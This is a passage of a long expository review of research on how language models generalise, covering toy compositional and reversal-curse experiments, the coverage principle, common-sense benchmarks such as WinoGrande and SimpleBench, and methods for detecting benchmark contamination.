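On the new pair, the models wrote the reasoning correctly every time but almost always gave the wrong answer. The opposite happened when models that had only ever shifted the alphabet first and moved the letter second were asked to switch the order. Their answers were always right, but their reasoning was always wrong. The order doesn't affect the final string, so they could follow the familiar order and still get the correct answer.

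*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* suggests that many apparent successes on new combinations of operations occur because a combination seen in training has the same effect. Its small models learned sequences of operations such as sorting letters and keeping only the vowels, which often give the same result in either order. Models that gave only final answers seemed to handle new sequences, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero when no training sequence had the same overall effect as a test sequence.

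Changes in length also caused failures. Zhao and colleagues trained models on strings of four letters, and these models failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with one number of steps failed on problems with a different number. Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question also lowered accuracy, and insertions lowered it most. Changes to the letters or the names of the operations lowered accuracy much more than changes elsewhere.

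The revised paper partly addresses the objection that tiny models tell us little about large ones. It covers models with 62,000 to three billion parameters trained from scratch, and two existing models, with eight and 14 billion parameters, that the researchers trained further on the same puzzles. All showed similar patterns. But even a three-billion-parameter model has no other knowledge if it was trained only on letter puzzles. It has at most three combinations from which to learn that operations can combine freely, whereas Kang's models needed dozens to do well. And if every training string has four letters, a model can reasonably learn that the answer has four letters.

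The paper's evidence is therefore too narrow to support its conclusion that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Further training on one narrow puzzle may also make a capable model less flexible. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles lack the richness of natural language, and that in realistic settings brittleness may be subtler and depend more on the task.

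They also found that models could generally handle a new combination after a very small amount of further training on it, a ratio of about 0.015%. They take this as a sign that success depends heavily on similar training data. The result fits the strong coverage thesis, which predicts that a few added examples will move the boundary. But the models could hardly have learned both operations from so little data, so they must already have learned most of what they needed.

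### How much prior exposure does later training need?

Current models are trained in several stages, and the later stages might extend what the first one taught. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using 100-million-parameter models and computer-generated arithmetic stories. They distinguished depth generalisation, which means solving problems that need more operations than any in training, from breadth generalisation, which means solving problems with a familiar structure in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo.

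For the depth test, the models first learned from 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning then had them attempt problems and made successful attempts more likely. The researchers counted a problem as solvable if at least one of 128 attempts got both the answer and every step right. Reinforcement learning on problems of familiar length produced no improvement by this measure, but it made the models' first attempts more reliable. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, improved results on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were much too hard for the models didn't produce such gains.

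For the breadth test, pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but any problems in a second setting had only two. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, with problems of all lengths. The models failed to transfer their skills to the second setting if it had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When its two-operation problems had made up 1%, the models succeeded there even on problems with 20 operations, with gains of up to 60 points.

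The experiment doesn't establish 1% as a general threshold, because it doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters. Here 1% was about 100 million tokens, while 1% of a 22-trillion-token corpus is 220 billion, far more than most subjects get. If the absolute amount is what matters, a large corpus will easily provide enough for many subjects that make up only a tiny part of it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried mid-training, an intermediate stage of ordinary next-token prediction on material close to what reinforcement learning will use. Splitting a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning gave results 10.8 points better on the hardest problems than using it all for reinforcement learning. The results count against Zhao's suggestion that models can't go beyond the number of steps they have practised, but they also show that reinforcement learning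 depends on what the earlier stage covered.

### Good predictions without the law

A model can predict almost perfectly within its range and still not have learned the rule that generated the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter model to predict where the planets would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further, on a small amount of data, to give the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law says that

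*F* ∝ *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them.

The model predicted the forces poorly, even for our own solar system, though it should have learned them easily if it already represented these quantities. The researchers used a program to find the formula that best described the model's predictions, and the program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In some of these formulas, the force didn't depend on distance.

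Models trained to predict moves in the board game Othello suggest that a model might learn only enough about the board to predict which moves can come next. When reconstructing the board from a list of moves, these models often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one.

One weakness of the planet test is that a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so even a physicist who saw only the orbits would struggle to work out the force in a new solar system. Vafa and colleagues gave the masses to their comparison program, which did recover Newton's law. This objection is weaker for our own solar system, where the extra training included 1% of the true forces.

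In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blamed the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the model had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned the bins' positions only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly learn a law that depends on them. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

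The new model learned different things depending on how many past positions it was given. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued it, much as Kepler would have. With only the last few positions, it developed internal representations of the forces. Newton's laws can determine the next position from just the last two if the interval is short, but a model with a long history can predict well without those laws. The same kind of data can therefore lead to either solution. But the researchers knew which law they were looking for when they chose how much history to allow, and a developer training a model on the web can't rely on having that knowledge.

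### Learning "A is B" without "B is A"

Another failure to generalise appears in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains, the researchers used GPT-4 to invent names and descriptions and paired them at random, so that no model could have seen the facts before. One training sentence stated that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". A model that has learned this can say what she directed but typically can't name the film's director. Each description belonged to only one person, so the reversed question had a single correct answer.

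"A is B" is shorthand, and swapping the two names doesn't always give a true sentence. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the problem using a relation and its inverse, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of". Models fail at recall more than at logic, since they can usually answer the reversed question if the original sentence is in the prompt.

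*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the problem partly to the training objective. A model that learns to predict the film from the name gets no practice at predicting the name from the film. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They report that the problem otherwise persists even with trillions of training tokens, because so many facts are rare. Unlike famous facts, rare ones may appear on the web in only one order.

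### When are two parts interchangeable?

Chang and colleagues' definition of coverage, originally called the coverage principle, offers one explanation for these failures. A model that relies on pattern matching can handle a new combination only if the training data shows that its parts are interchangeable with parts the model has seen in the right place. In a made-up example, each input names a person, the thing they carry objects on and a direction. The output is the room they reach. The first two words together determine a starting room, which is not given in the data.

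| Training input | Output |
|---|---|
| Ana, tray, north | hall |
| Ben, trolley, north | hall |
| Ana, tray, east | garden |
| Ben, trolley, east | garden |
| Ana, tray, south | study |
| Cara, basket, west | office |

"Ben, trolley, south" isn't in the table. But the table lists both "Ana, tray" and "Ben, trolley" for two other directions, and they give the same result in each, so a learner can swap one for the other and answer "study". These two shared contexts are the evidence for the swap, so *k* is 2.

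Suppose Cara also starts in the same room. "Cara, basket, south" should then lead to the study too, and every step needed to work that out has occurred somewhere in training. But the table never shows Cara going in the same direction as Ana or Ben, so a learner can't tell from it that she starts where they do. Adding the single row "Ana, tray, west: office" would bring the question within coverage for a learner that needs only one shared context to infer a shared starting room.

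To test this, Chang and colleagues trained models on a larger version with 50 symbols and random rules. The models learned to answer a test question sooner when more shared contexts supported it. On questions outside coverage, accuracy stayed at about 2%, the level of guessing, however long training lasted. Those questions depended on random rules that no learner could have inferred from the training data, so the low accuracy is weak evidence about the models' ability to reason.

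They also proved how much data such a learner needs. If there are *n* symbols, the number of training examples required to handle every combination of familiar steps grows roughly as

*n*<sup>*c*</sup>, where *c* = 2.5 − 0.5/*k*.

In the experiments, *c* was about 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols required nearly five times as many examples. *c* was about the same for models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Writing out the intermediate steps helped more than increasing model size, lowering *c* from 2.58 to 1.76 on a three-step task.

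Some tasks remained difficult even when the models were trained on nearly all the possible data. For example, if the trolley can't go down stairs, the answer depends on the starting room and again on what the person is using. "Ana, tray" and "Ben, trolley" are then no longer interchangeable, even though both start in the same room. On tasks like this, the models formed separate representations of the same intermediate result for different inputs. Writing out the steps helped but didn't solve the problem. Many everyday situations have this structure. For example, a tray's contents may move with it but slide off if it tilts.

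The reversal curse fits the same account, because sentences that put the name before the description provide no evidence about which words can replace one another in sentences that put the description first.

### From toy worlds to the web

Some of these findings seem to carry over to large models. The failures of Kang's and Zhao's models outside the training range persisted as the models grew, and the amount of data that Chang's models needed hardly changed with size. The reversal curse affects models trained on trillions of tokens. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* reports that Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, became much better at predicting what computer programs output when its further training included programs equivalent to those in the test. On this view, large models have the same limits as small ones, but the limits are harder to see because large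 models' training data covers so much.

The opposing view is that toy worlds leave out what makes generalisation possible. Chang and colleagues assigned their rules at random so that only pattern matching could succeed. They suggest that in natural language a model can also use general properties, such as that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum, or apply one operation at many points in a problem. Web text also offers far more variety than six or sixty combinations of objects, and variety helped Kang's models most. Zhang's results also indicate that a little earlier experience can be enough for later training to extend a skill.

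Toy experiments are probably most reliable as a guide to how models handle arbitrary facts, such as who directed a film, because a model can't work out a missing fact from a general rule. They are a less certain guide to cases like the mug on the tray, where one rule about supports applies to countless objects. Even so, the balls in Kang's experiment followed a law as simple as any in common sense, and the models still didn't apply it at new speeds. Training on billions of other documents or videos might give a model a stronger preference for such laws, but an experiment that starts with an untrained model can't test that.

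## What do scores on written common-sense tests measure?

Researchers mostly use written tests to measure how much common sense large models have, since studying small models trained from scratch can't show this. Nearly anyone can answer the test questions. A high score may mean that a model has common sense, but it may also mean that the wording of the questions reveals the answers, or that the questions were in the training data.

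### The main tests

Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2012. Each item contains an ambiguous pronoun, as in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large." A reader knows that "it" means the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase, so the two sentences form a minimal pair, meaning they differ in one small respect that reverses the answer. Experts wrote the 273 items and chose the words so that counting phrases on the web wouldn't help. The designers pointed out that this safeguard would work only as long as nobody posted the answers online.

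WinoGrande has the same format but more than 40,000 items. Crowdworkers wrote them, and a program filtered them to remove easy clues. In one item, a GPS and a map helped someone get home, and the reader has to say which one "got turned off" when the person got lost.

Each PIQA question gives an everyday physical goal and two proposed methods, only one of which works. For example, one goal is to make Halloween lanterns, and the correct method is to draw ghost faces on empty milk bottles and put a candle in each. Each HellaSwag question describes a situation and gives four options for what happens next. In one, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath. The right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again.

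| Test | Guessing | GPT-3 (2020) | UNICORN (2021) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79% | 94% | 96% |
| PIQA | 50% | 83% | 90% | 95% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 78% | 91% | 94% |

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports the model's scores when its prompt included solved examples. UNICORN, whose scores Li and colleagues report, had additional training on six common-sense datasets, including these three. It scored higher than GPT-3 on all three tests with 11 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, so training on similar questions more than made up for its smaller size.

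GPT-3 scored between 88% and 90% on the original Winograd items. Tang (2026) notes in *BrainBench* that leading models now come close to human scores on most tests of this kind. People miss about one question in twenty, so a difference of a point or two between the best models may depend on a few ambiguous or mislabelled questions.

### Clues in the answer options

Researchers often test a language model on multiple-choice questions without asking it to name an option. They calculate how probable each option is as a continuation of the question and count the most probable as the model's choice. Li and colleagues mainly used the score

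score = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | question, *y*<sub>1</sub> … *y*<sub>*i*−1</sub>),

where *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*n*</sub> are the tokens of the answer. Dividing by *n* keeps long answers from losing simply because they are long.

Li and colleagues then left out the question and scored the answer options alone. If the options contained no clues, a model should do no better than guessing. They ran this check on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and on five smaller models trained on the same data. The tests included Social IQa, which has three options per question.

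| Test | Smallest model, answers only | Smallest model, full question | Gopher, answers only | Gopher, full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 26% | 28% | 57% | 79% |
| PIQA | 60% | 63% | 73% | 80% |
| Social IQa | 36% | 42% | 36% | 50% |
| WinoGrande | 49% | 51% | 51% | 71% |

Gopher picked the right ending for more than half the HellaSwag stories without seeing the story. The smallest model, with 44 million parameters, could hardly do this. So on HellaSwag and PIQA, part of the improvement with size came from larger models being better at picking the likely answer from the choices alone. On WinoGrande and Social IQa, the choices alone were almost no help, so Gopher's gains there are better evidence that it was using the question.

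Picking the likely answer without seeing the question may itself take some common sense. A method that involves standing a lit candle in a paper bag is bad whatever its purpose, and a model that rejects it without the question may have learned something about fire. Subtracting the answers-only score can therefore understate a model's common sense. On some tests, that score is also high enough to leave little room for improvement. Seeing the question could have raised Gopher's PIQA score by at most 27 points, and it raised the score by 7, about a quarter of the possible gain. Gopher made about half of the possible gain on HellaSwag and about two fifths on WinoGrande.

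The method of scoring can matter as much as the model. For a version with seven billion parameters, Li and colleagues varied the formula, the layout of the question and which part of the text to score. HellaSwag results ranged from 51% to 70% and PIQA results from 63% to 79%, while WinoGrande results moved by only two points. One of the formulas,

log *p*(answer | question) − log *p*(answer),

removes the advantage of answers that sound likely on their own. Two papers that use different formulas can report quite different scores for the same model.

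Li and colleagues estimated from the trend with size that a model would need over 100 trillion parameters to match people on every test except HellaSwag. Their estimate assumed that only size would change. UNICORN had already scored 91% on WinoGrande with 11 billion parameters, though only after being trained on that kind of question.

### Scoring the pairs together

The two sentences in a minimal pair have different answers, so a clue that points to the same answer in both will be right exactly once. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore gave credit only when a model got both sentences right, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. After they trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande's training questions, it got 90% of the original Winograd sentences right, but both sentences in only 79% of the pairs. On WinoGrande, scoring by pair instead of by sentence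 lowered its score from 71% to 58%.

These drops are weaker evidence of clues than they look, because a model that gets 90% of sentences right and makes its mistakes at random will get both sentences right in only about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs.

Elazar and colleagues also deleted parts of the sentences. With both nouns gone, the trophy sentence becomes "doesn't fit into because it is too large". RoBERTa still solved 40% of such pairs on the original challenge and 31% on WinoGrande. The researchers argued that people couldn't solve such nonsense, and concluded that the sentences contained hidden clues. But the model still received "trophy" and "suitcase" as the two possible answers, and a person who saw those could easily guess that the trophy was supposed to go into the suitcase.

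A stricter check kept only the part of the sentence with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". RoBERTa solved 34% of these pairs on the original challenge. Other researchers had already identified 37 items that simple associations could solve, such as one in which either ankles or crutches will soon be "unnecessary". Without those items the score was 25%, the same as guessing, and on WinoGrande it was 22%. The clues in this part of the sentence therefore seem to have been mostly in a small number of badly chosen items. RoBERTa solved the trophy sentence in both altered forms, and Elazar and colleagues suspect that it had memorised this famous example.

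To test what models had learned from pretraining alone, researchers replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and hid the last word. The model had to choose between "large" and "small" for "the trophy is too ...", and again for "the brown suitcase is too ...". On WinoGrande, six models got between 53% and 59% of single sentences right, but they got both sentences right in only 8% to 21% of pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing.

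The larger RoBERTa got 55% of sentences right, but got both sentences right in only 12.5% of pairs. These figures mean it chose the same word for both sentences in about 85% of pairs, so it was mostly ignoring which noun it had been given. Someone who saw only the 55% might have concluded that the model had a little common sense.

Elazar and colleagues concluded that these models had learned almost no common sense of this kind in pretraining, and that adding thousands of practice questions was an inefficient way to teach it. Their conclusion doesn't extend to later models. Without any practice on WinoGrande, Gopher got 71% of single sentences right, compared with 51% when it saw only the part from the noun onwards.

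### When the questions have leaked

Suppose that 30% of a test's questions are in the training data. A model gets 95% of those right and 75% of the others. Its reported score is

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 75% = 81%,

which is six points higher than it would get on new questions of the same difficulty. If researchers can identify the leaked questions, they can leave them out and report 75%. If their check finds only half of them, the supposedly clean questions still include some leaked ones, and the corrected score is

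(0.15 × 95% + 0.70 × 75%) / 0.85 ≈ 78.5%.

A corrected score is therefore only as good as the search for leaks.

OpenAI's researchers tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left many of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that the researchers instead flagged every test question that shared a sequence of 13 words with the training data, then compared the score on the whole test with the score on the unflagged questions.

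The check flagged 29% of PIQA, and GPT-3 scored three points lower on the rest than on the full test, which means it did about ten points better on the flagged questions than on the others. OpenAI's researchers doubted that memorisation explained the gap. They had collected the training data before the PIQA test questions came out, and the correct answers were not public. The data did contain some of the web pages that the crowdworkers had used to write the questions, but a model one twenty-fifth the size, which could memorise much less, showed a similar drop. The researchers suspected that questions copied from web pages were simply easier, but they couldn't prove it.

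For the Winograd challenge, the check flagged 45% of the items, and the score on the rest was 2.6% lower. When the researchers looked at the matches by hand, they found that 132 of the schemas were in the training data, although in a different format from the one used for testing. The leaked items seem to have raised the score only slightly, but this comparison assumes that the flagged and unflagged items were equally hard. If the leaked items were harder, memorisation could have raised the score by more than the comparison shows.

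Overlapping words can also raise false alarms. The same check flagged over 90% of the questions in three reading tests. In every case the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question or its answer.

### How researchers look for leaks

Searching for shared word sequences requires access to the training data. Other methods need only the model.

In 2023, Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed using the order of a test's questions to detect whether a model was trained on them. Test designers usually publish their questions in a single file, in an arbitrary order. A model that was not trained on the file should be no more likely to favor that order than any other. A researcher can calculate the probability that the model assigns to the file in its published order and in 99 random orders. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order has a one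 in a hundred chance of being the most probable. This method misses leaks if the training data contained the questions separately or in a different order.

Unusually high probability can also give a leak away. Researchers measure how predictable a text is by its perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token<sub>*i*</sub> | earlier tokens)),

which is low when the model predicts each token well. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) compares a test's perplexity with that of text the model has memorised and text it has never seen. For GPT-3 and three versions of Meta's LLaMA, three reading tests looked at least partly memorised, and more so for the larger models. But the tests consist largely of passages from other sources, so the models may have memorised the passages without seeing the questions, as OpenAI found with GPT-3.

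All these methods look for the original wording. A forum post that reads "My cup won't go in the bag, it's just too big" would teach the same lesson as the trophy sentence, but the two share no sequence of 13 words. The post also isn't part of the published order, and it may do little to make the trophy sentence's exact wording more predictable. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other material that can remain after exact copies are removed, including fragments of solutions, discussions of a question, and text that other models generated.

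Comparing test release dates can detect such material because the method doesn't depend on wording. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, found that models did surprisingly well on tests released before their training data was collected and less well on later ones, even after allowing for difficulty. This suggests that the training data included the older tests or practice material for them. The comparison can't identify which questions leaked, and newer tests may differ from older ones in ways that difficulty measures miss.

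### Reworded questions in the training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data. They examined all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. One program found the training texts closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model then classified them as duplicates or not. A text counted as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question.

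They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, which come from programming competitions. The judge compared each problem with hundreds of candidate texts, so even a low error rate could have produced some false matches, although a stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed less than 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

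One of Olmo 3's post-training datasets also accidentally included exact copies of at least half the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic test on which the model's developers had reported a score. They have since corrected the mistake.

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested whether training on reworded test questions raises scores. They trained Olmo 3 on rewordings of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, with solutions written by a stronger model. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to about 86%. It rose just as much on the other half, which had not been used in training, so memorized answers alone can't explain the gain. Training on texts about similar subjects that weren't rewordings of the questions made almost no difference.

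Some researchers use the term "shallow generalisation" when practice on some of a test's questions improves performance on the rest of that test but not on related tests. The evidence that the gains don't carry over is limited. Olmo 3 stayed at about 28% on the related test, which uses detective stories, but guessing gets 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show any benefit. Practice on reworded MBPP problems raised accuracy on a different programming test from 55% to 67%. Practice on reworded logic puzzles mostly had little effect, and one set of rewordings lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

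In a further experiment, the researchers used a more realistic dose, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewordings of MuSR questions. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half of the questions they had not practised than copies trained without the rewordings. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the copy without rewordings got worse during training.

These tests are about programming and logic, where it is fairly clear whether two problems have the same solution. It is often less clear for common-sense questions. A reader could learn what the trophy sentence requires from a story about a sofa that is too big for a lift, and the story would arguably count as a duplicate under the definition used for Olmo 3. But children learn about size from such experiences, and people don't consider that cheating. So for common-sense questions there is no sharp line between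 a leaked test and ordinary near coverage, where the training data contains close variants of a question. These variants don't make a score worse at predicting how a model will handle familiar everyday questions, but they do make it weaker evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar situations.

### SimpleBench

As scores on the older tests approached the human level, researchers wrote new ones on which people still did better. The best known is SimpleBench, which covers space and time, social situations, and trick questions. In one of its public examples, someone puts ice cubes into a pan that is frying an egg, and the question is how many whole cubes are left a little later. The answer is none, because they have melted, but a model may try to calculate it from the numbers in the question. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and the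 score is averaged over five runs. The standard instructions tell the model to choose "the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint to consider more than the arithmetic.

SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives a human average of 83.7% and a score of 41.7% for o1-preview, the best of the first 13 models its team tested. GPT-4o got 17.8%, about the same as guessing, and the smaller GPT-4o mini got 10.7%. A score below guessing suggests that the wrong options misled the model.

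Scores then rose quickly. Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in November 2025. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79.6%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's record of the leaderboard on 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, both above the human average. GPT-6 Astra was level with people at 83.6%. (Tabbit adds that it couldn't later recheck these figures against the original page.)

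The human average is too uncertain to show exactly when models overtook people. It comes from 225 answers, 25 from each of nine people. Even if we treat every answer as independent, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 89%. Each question also got only about one human answer, which is too few to show which questions people find ambiguous.

The rise from 42% to 87% in about two years is far too large to be chance, and it means that the latest models rarely fall for this kind of trick. The cause is harder to establish because part of the test is public, people have discussed its questions widely, and developers were improving their models' reasoning over the same period.

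### BrainBench and tests of reliability

Tang's BrainBench, from March 2026, has 100 questions in 20 categories, each built around a particular kind of mistake. For example, if your internet connection is down, should you google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider? Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 80.3% when it reasoned at length before answering. GPT-5.4 got 74.0% in the same mode, and GPT-4o got 39.7%.

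Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people but didn't test any people, so the size of the gap between people and models is unknown. The categories also came from mistakes models were known to make, including a widely shared one about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. A score of 80% on such questions therefore doesn't mean a model gets a fifth of everyday questions wrong.

BrainBench also measures consistency, the share of questions that a model gets right on every run. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74%, six points below its accuracy, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 58%, sixteen points below. A model that gets a question right on only some runs evidently has the knowledge it needs but doesn't use it reliably.

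The results for single categories are much less certain. Tang argues that longer reasoning can make models abandon correct answers, because GPT-5.4's accuracy on simple physics questions fell by 27 points when it reasoned at length. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its totals of 300 answers per model correspond to three runs. With five questions in a category, three runs give 15 answers, so a drop of 27 points is a difference of four answers.

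*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a larger test from Google DeepMind researchers in November 2026, focuses mainly on reliability. It has 544 easy questions, some with pictures, in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related versions. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%.

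Scores inevitably drop somewhat under the stricter rule, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four unrelated questions all right only about 89% of the time. The stricter score is still useful to people who want to rely on a model, since they want all their easy questions answered correctly. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the test measures how well models read pictures more than it measures common sense in text.

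### What private questions protect against

Test designers often keep some or all of their questions private. For example, only about a fifth of the questions in Humanity's First Exam are public. Keeping questions private stops people from posting them on web pages that end up in training data, and it stops developers from training on the exact questions. The protection is weaker for models that run only on their developers' computers, because researchers have to send the questions there to test them.

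Even when a test is kept secret, a model's training data can include the sources people used to write the questions. PIQA's answers were hidden, but GPT-3's training data included some of the web pages behind the questions. The wording of secret questions can contain clues to the answers, and secrecy makes those clues harder for outsiders to find. A developer can also test many versions of a model on the private questions and release the one that scores highest, so its score may partly reflect luck.

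The main weakness of private questions is that they usually resemble the public ones. In the MuSR experiment, training a model on rewordings of half the questions raised its score on the other half by 20 points, although it had never seen them. A developer could likewise generate thousands of variants of a test's public questions and train on them, which would raise the private score without any private question leaking. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second test on the same subject alongside the first. If a model has learned only the style of one test, its score on the other should hardly change, provided that the second test is easy enough for an improvement to show.

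## Do models still succeed when a familiar question is altered?

A model that has learned only the style of a test should do worse when someone alters the questions. Researchers can change details that don't matter, such as names and numbers, and check whether the model does as well as before. They can also make a small change that alters the right answer, and check whether the model's answer changes too. For example, suppose a question says that Ana carries a mug on a tray from the kitchen to another room, and asks where the mug ends up. The model should give the same location if the mug is replaced with a bowl, but a different one if Ana takes the mug off the tray before she leaves the kitchen.

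An alteration can also make a question harder, in which case even a model that reasons well will do worse. These tests are hard to interpret largely because it is unclear whether the original and altered questions are equally difficult.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models could already do and changed a background rule in each. They describe a task as a function *f*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*), where *x* is the question and *w* is the set of conditions that apply. For addition, *w* normally includes the assumption that numbers are in base 10. Adding column by column also works in base 9, but columns carry at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 48 is 84 instead of 83. A model that has learned the method should manage both bases, while one that has mostly stored base-10 sums should fail in base 9.

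Other tasks involved a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and compass directions that point the wrong way. To check that a model had understood the new rule, the researchers also asked it a much simpler question, such as which number comes next in base 9.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2 mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the originals. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed checks that it understood the altered rules, so misunderstanding them can't explain most of its drop. Giving it up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

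The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with the one that guitarists use most. As with the shift ciphers, the models were more accurate on more common versions. Common sense sometimes made the models less accurate. They judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises more accurately when the premises were true in the real world, although the truth of the premises makes no difference to whether an argument is valid.

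Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the original and altered versions of a task may not be equally hard. Base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and a musician asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key may take the extra step of recalling it in the usual key and then transposing it. They also didn't test people, who would surely be slower in base 9 too. Models that did well on the original tasks tended to do well on the altered ones, so the two abilities overlap. The results fit the weak coverage thesis, that more coverage makes success more likely, but they don't show that the models could only recite.

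Later studies found similar problems in newer models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that rules contradicting real-world facts lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 74.8% to 41.2%, and a three-billion-parameter model's from 64.2% to 36.0%. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models that had to infer altered arithmetic rules from examples often gave the ordinary arithmetic answer. These errors are more informative than a low score, because difficulty alone would produce many kinds of errors.

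Two other results are harder to interpret. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) found that the reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect at predicting the effect of a change to a program, but got under half right when they also had to reason backwards from what the program had done. That extra step makes the task harder for anyone. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended "what if" questions, and all were far from perfect. But long answers about chains of consequences are difficult even when the premise is ordinary.

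### One family puzzle with different numbers

Changing only the numbers in a puzzle should change its difficulty much less. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle they call "Alice in Wonderland" in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is also his sister.

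The researchers tested each of four versions at least 30 times. GPT-4 was almost never right when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but almost always right when she had four brothers and one sister. Averaged over all four versions, GPT-4o got 59% right, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models got less than 40% right, and many got none.

Besides using different numbers, one version mentions the sisters first and the other mentions the brothers first, so some of the difference in results may come from word order. Word order shouldn't affect the answer either, so this doesn't excuse the models, but the study can't show which detail caused the errors.

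The researchers also asked control questions with almost the same wording. One asked for the total number of girls, which is the same answer as for the original question, and models did well whatever the numbers. They could therefore count Alice as a girl and add one, but they often failed to answer from the brother's point of view.

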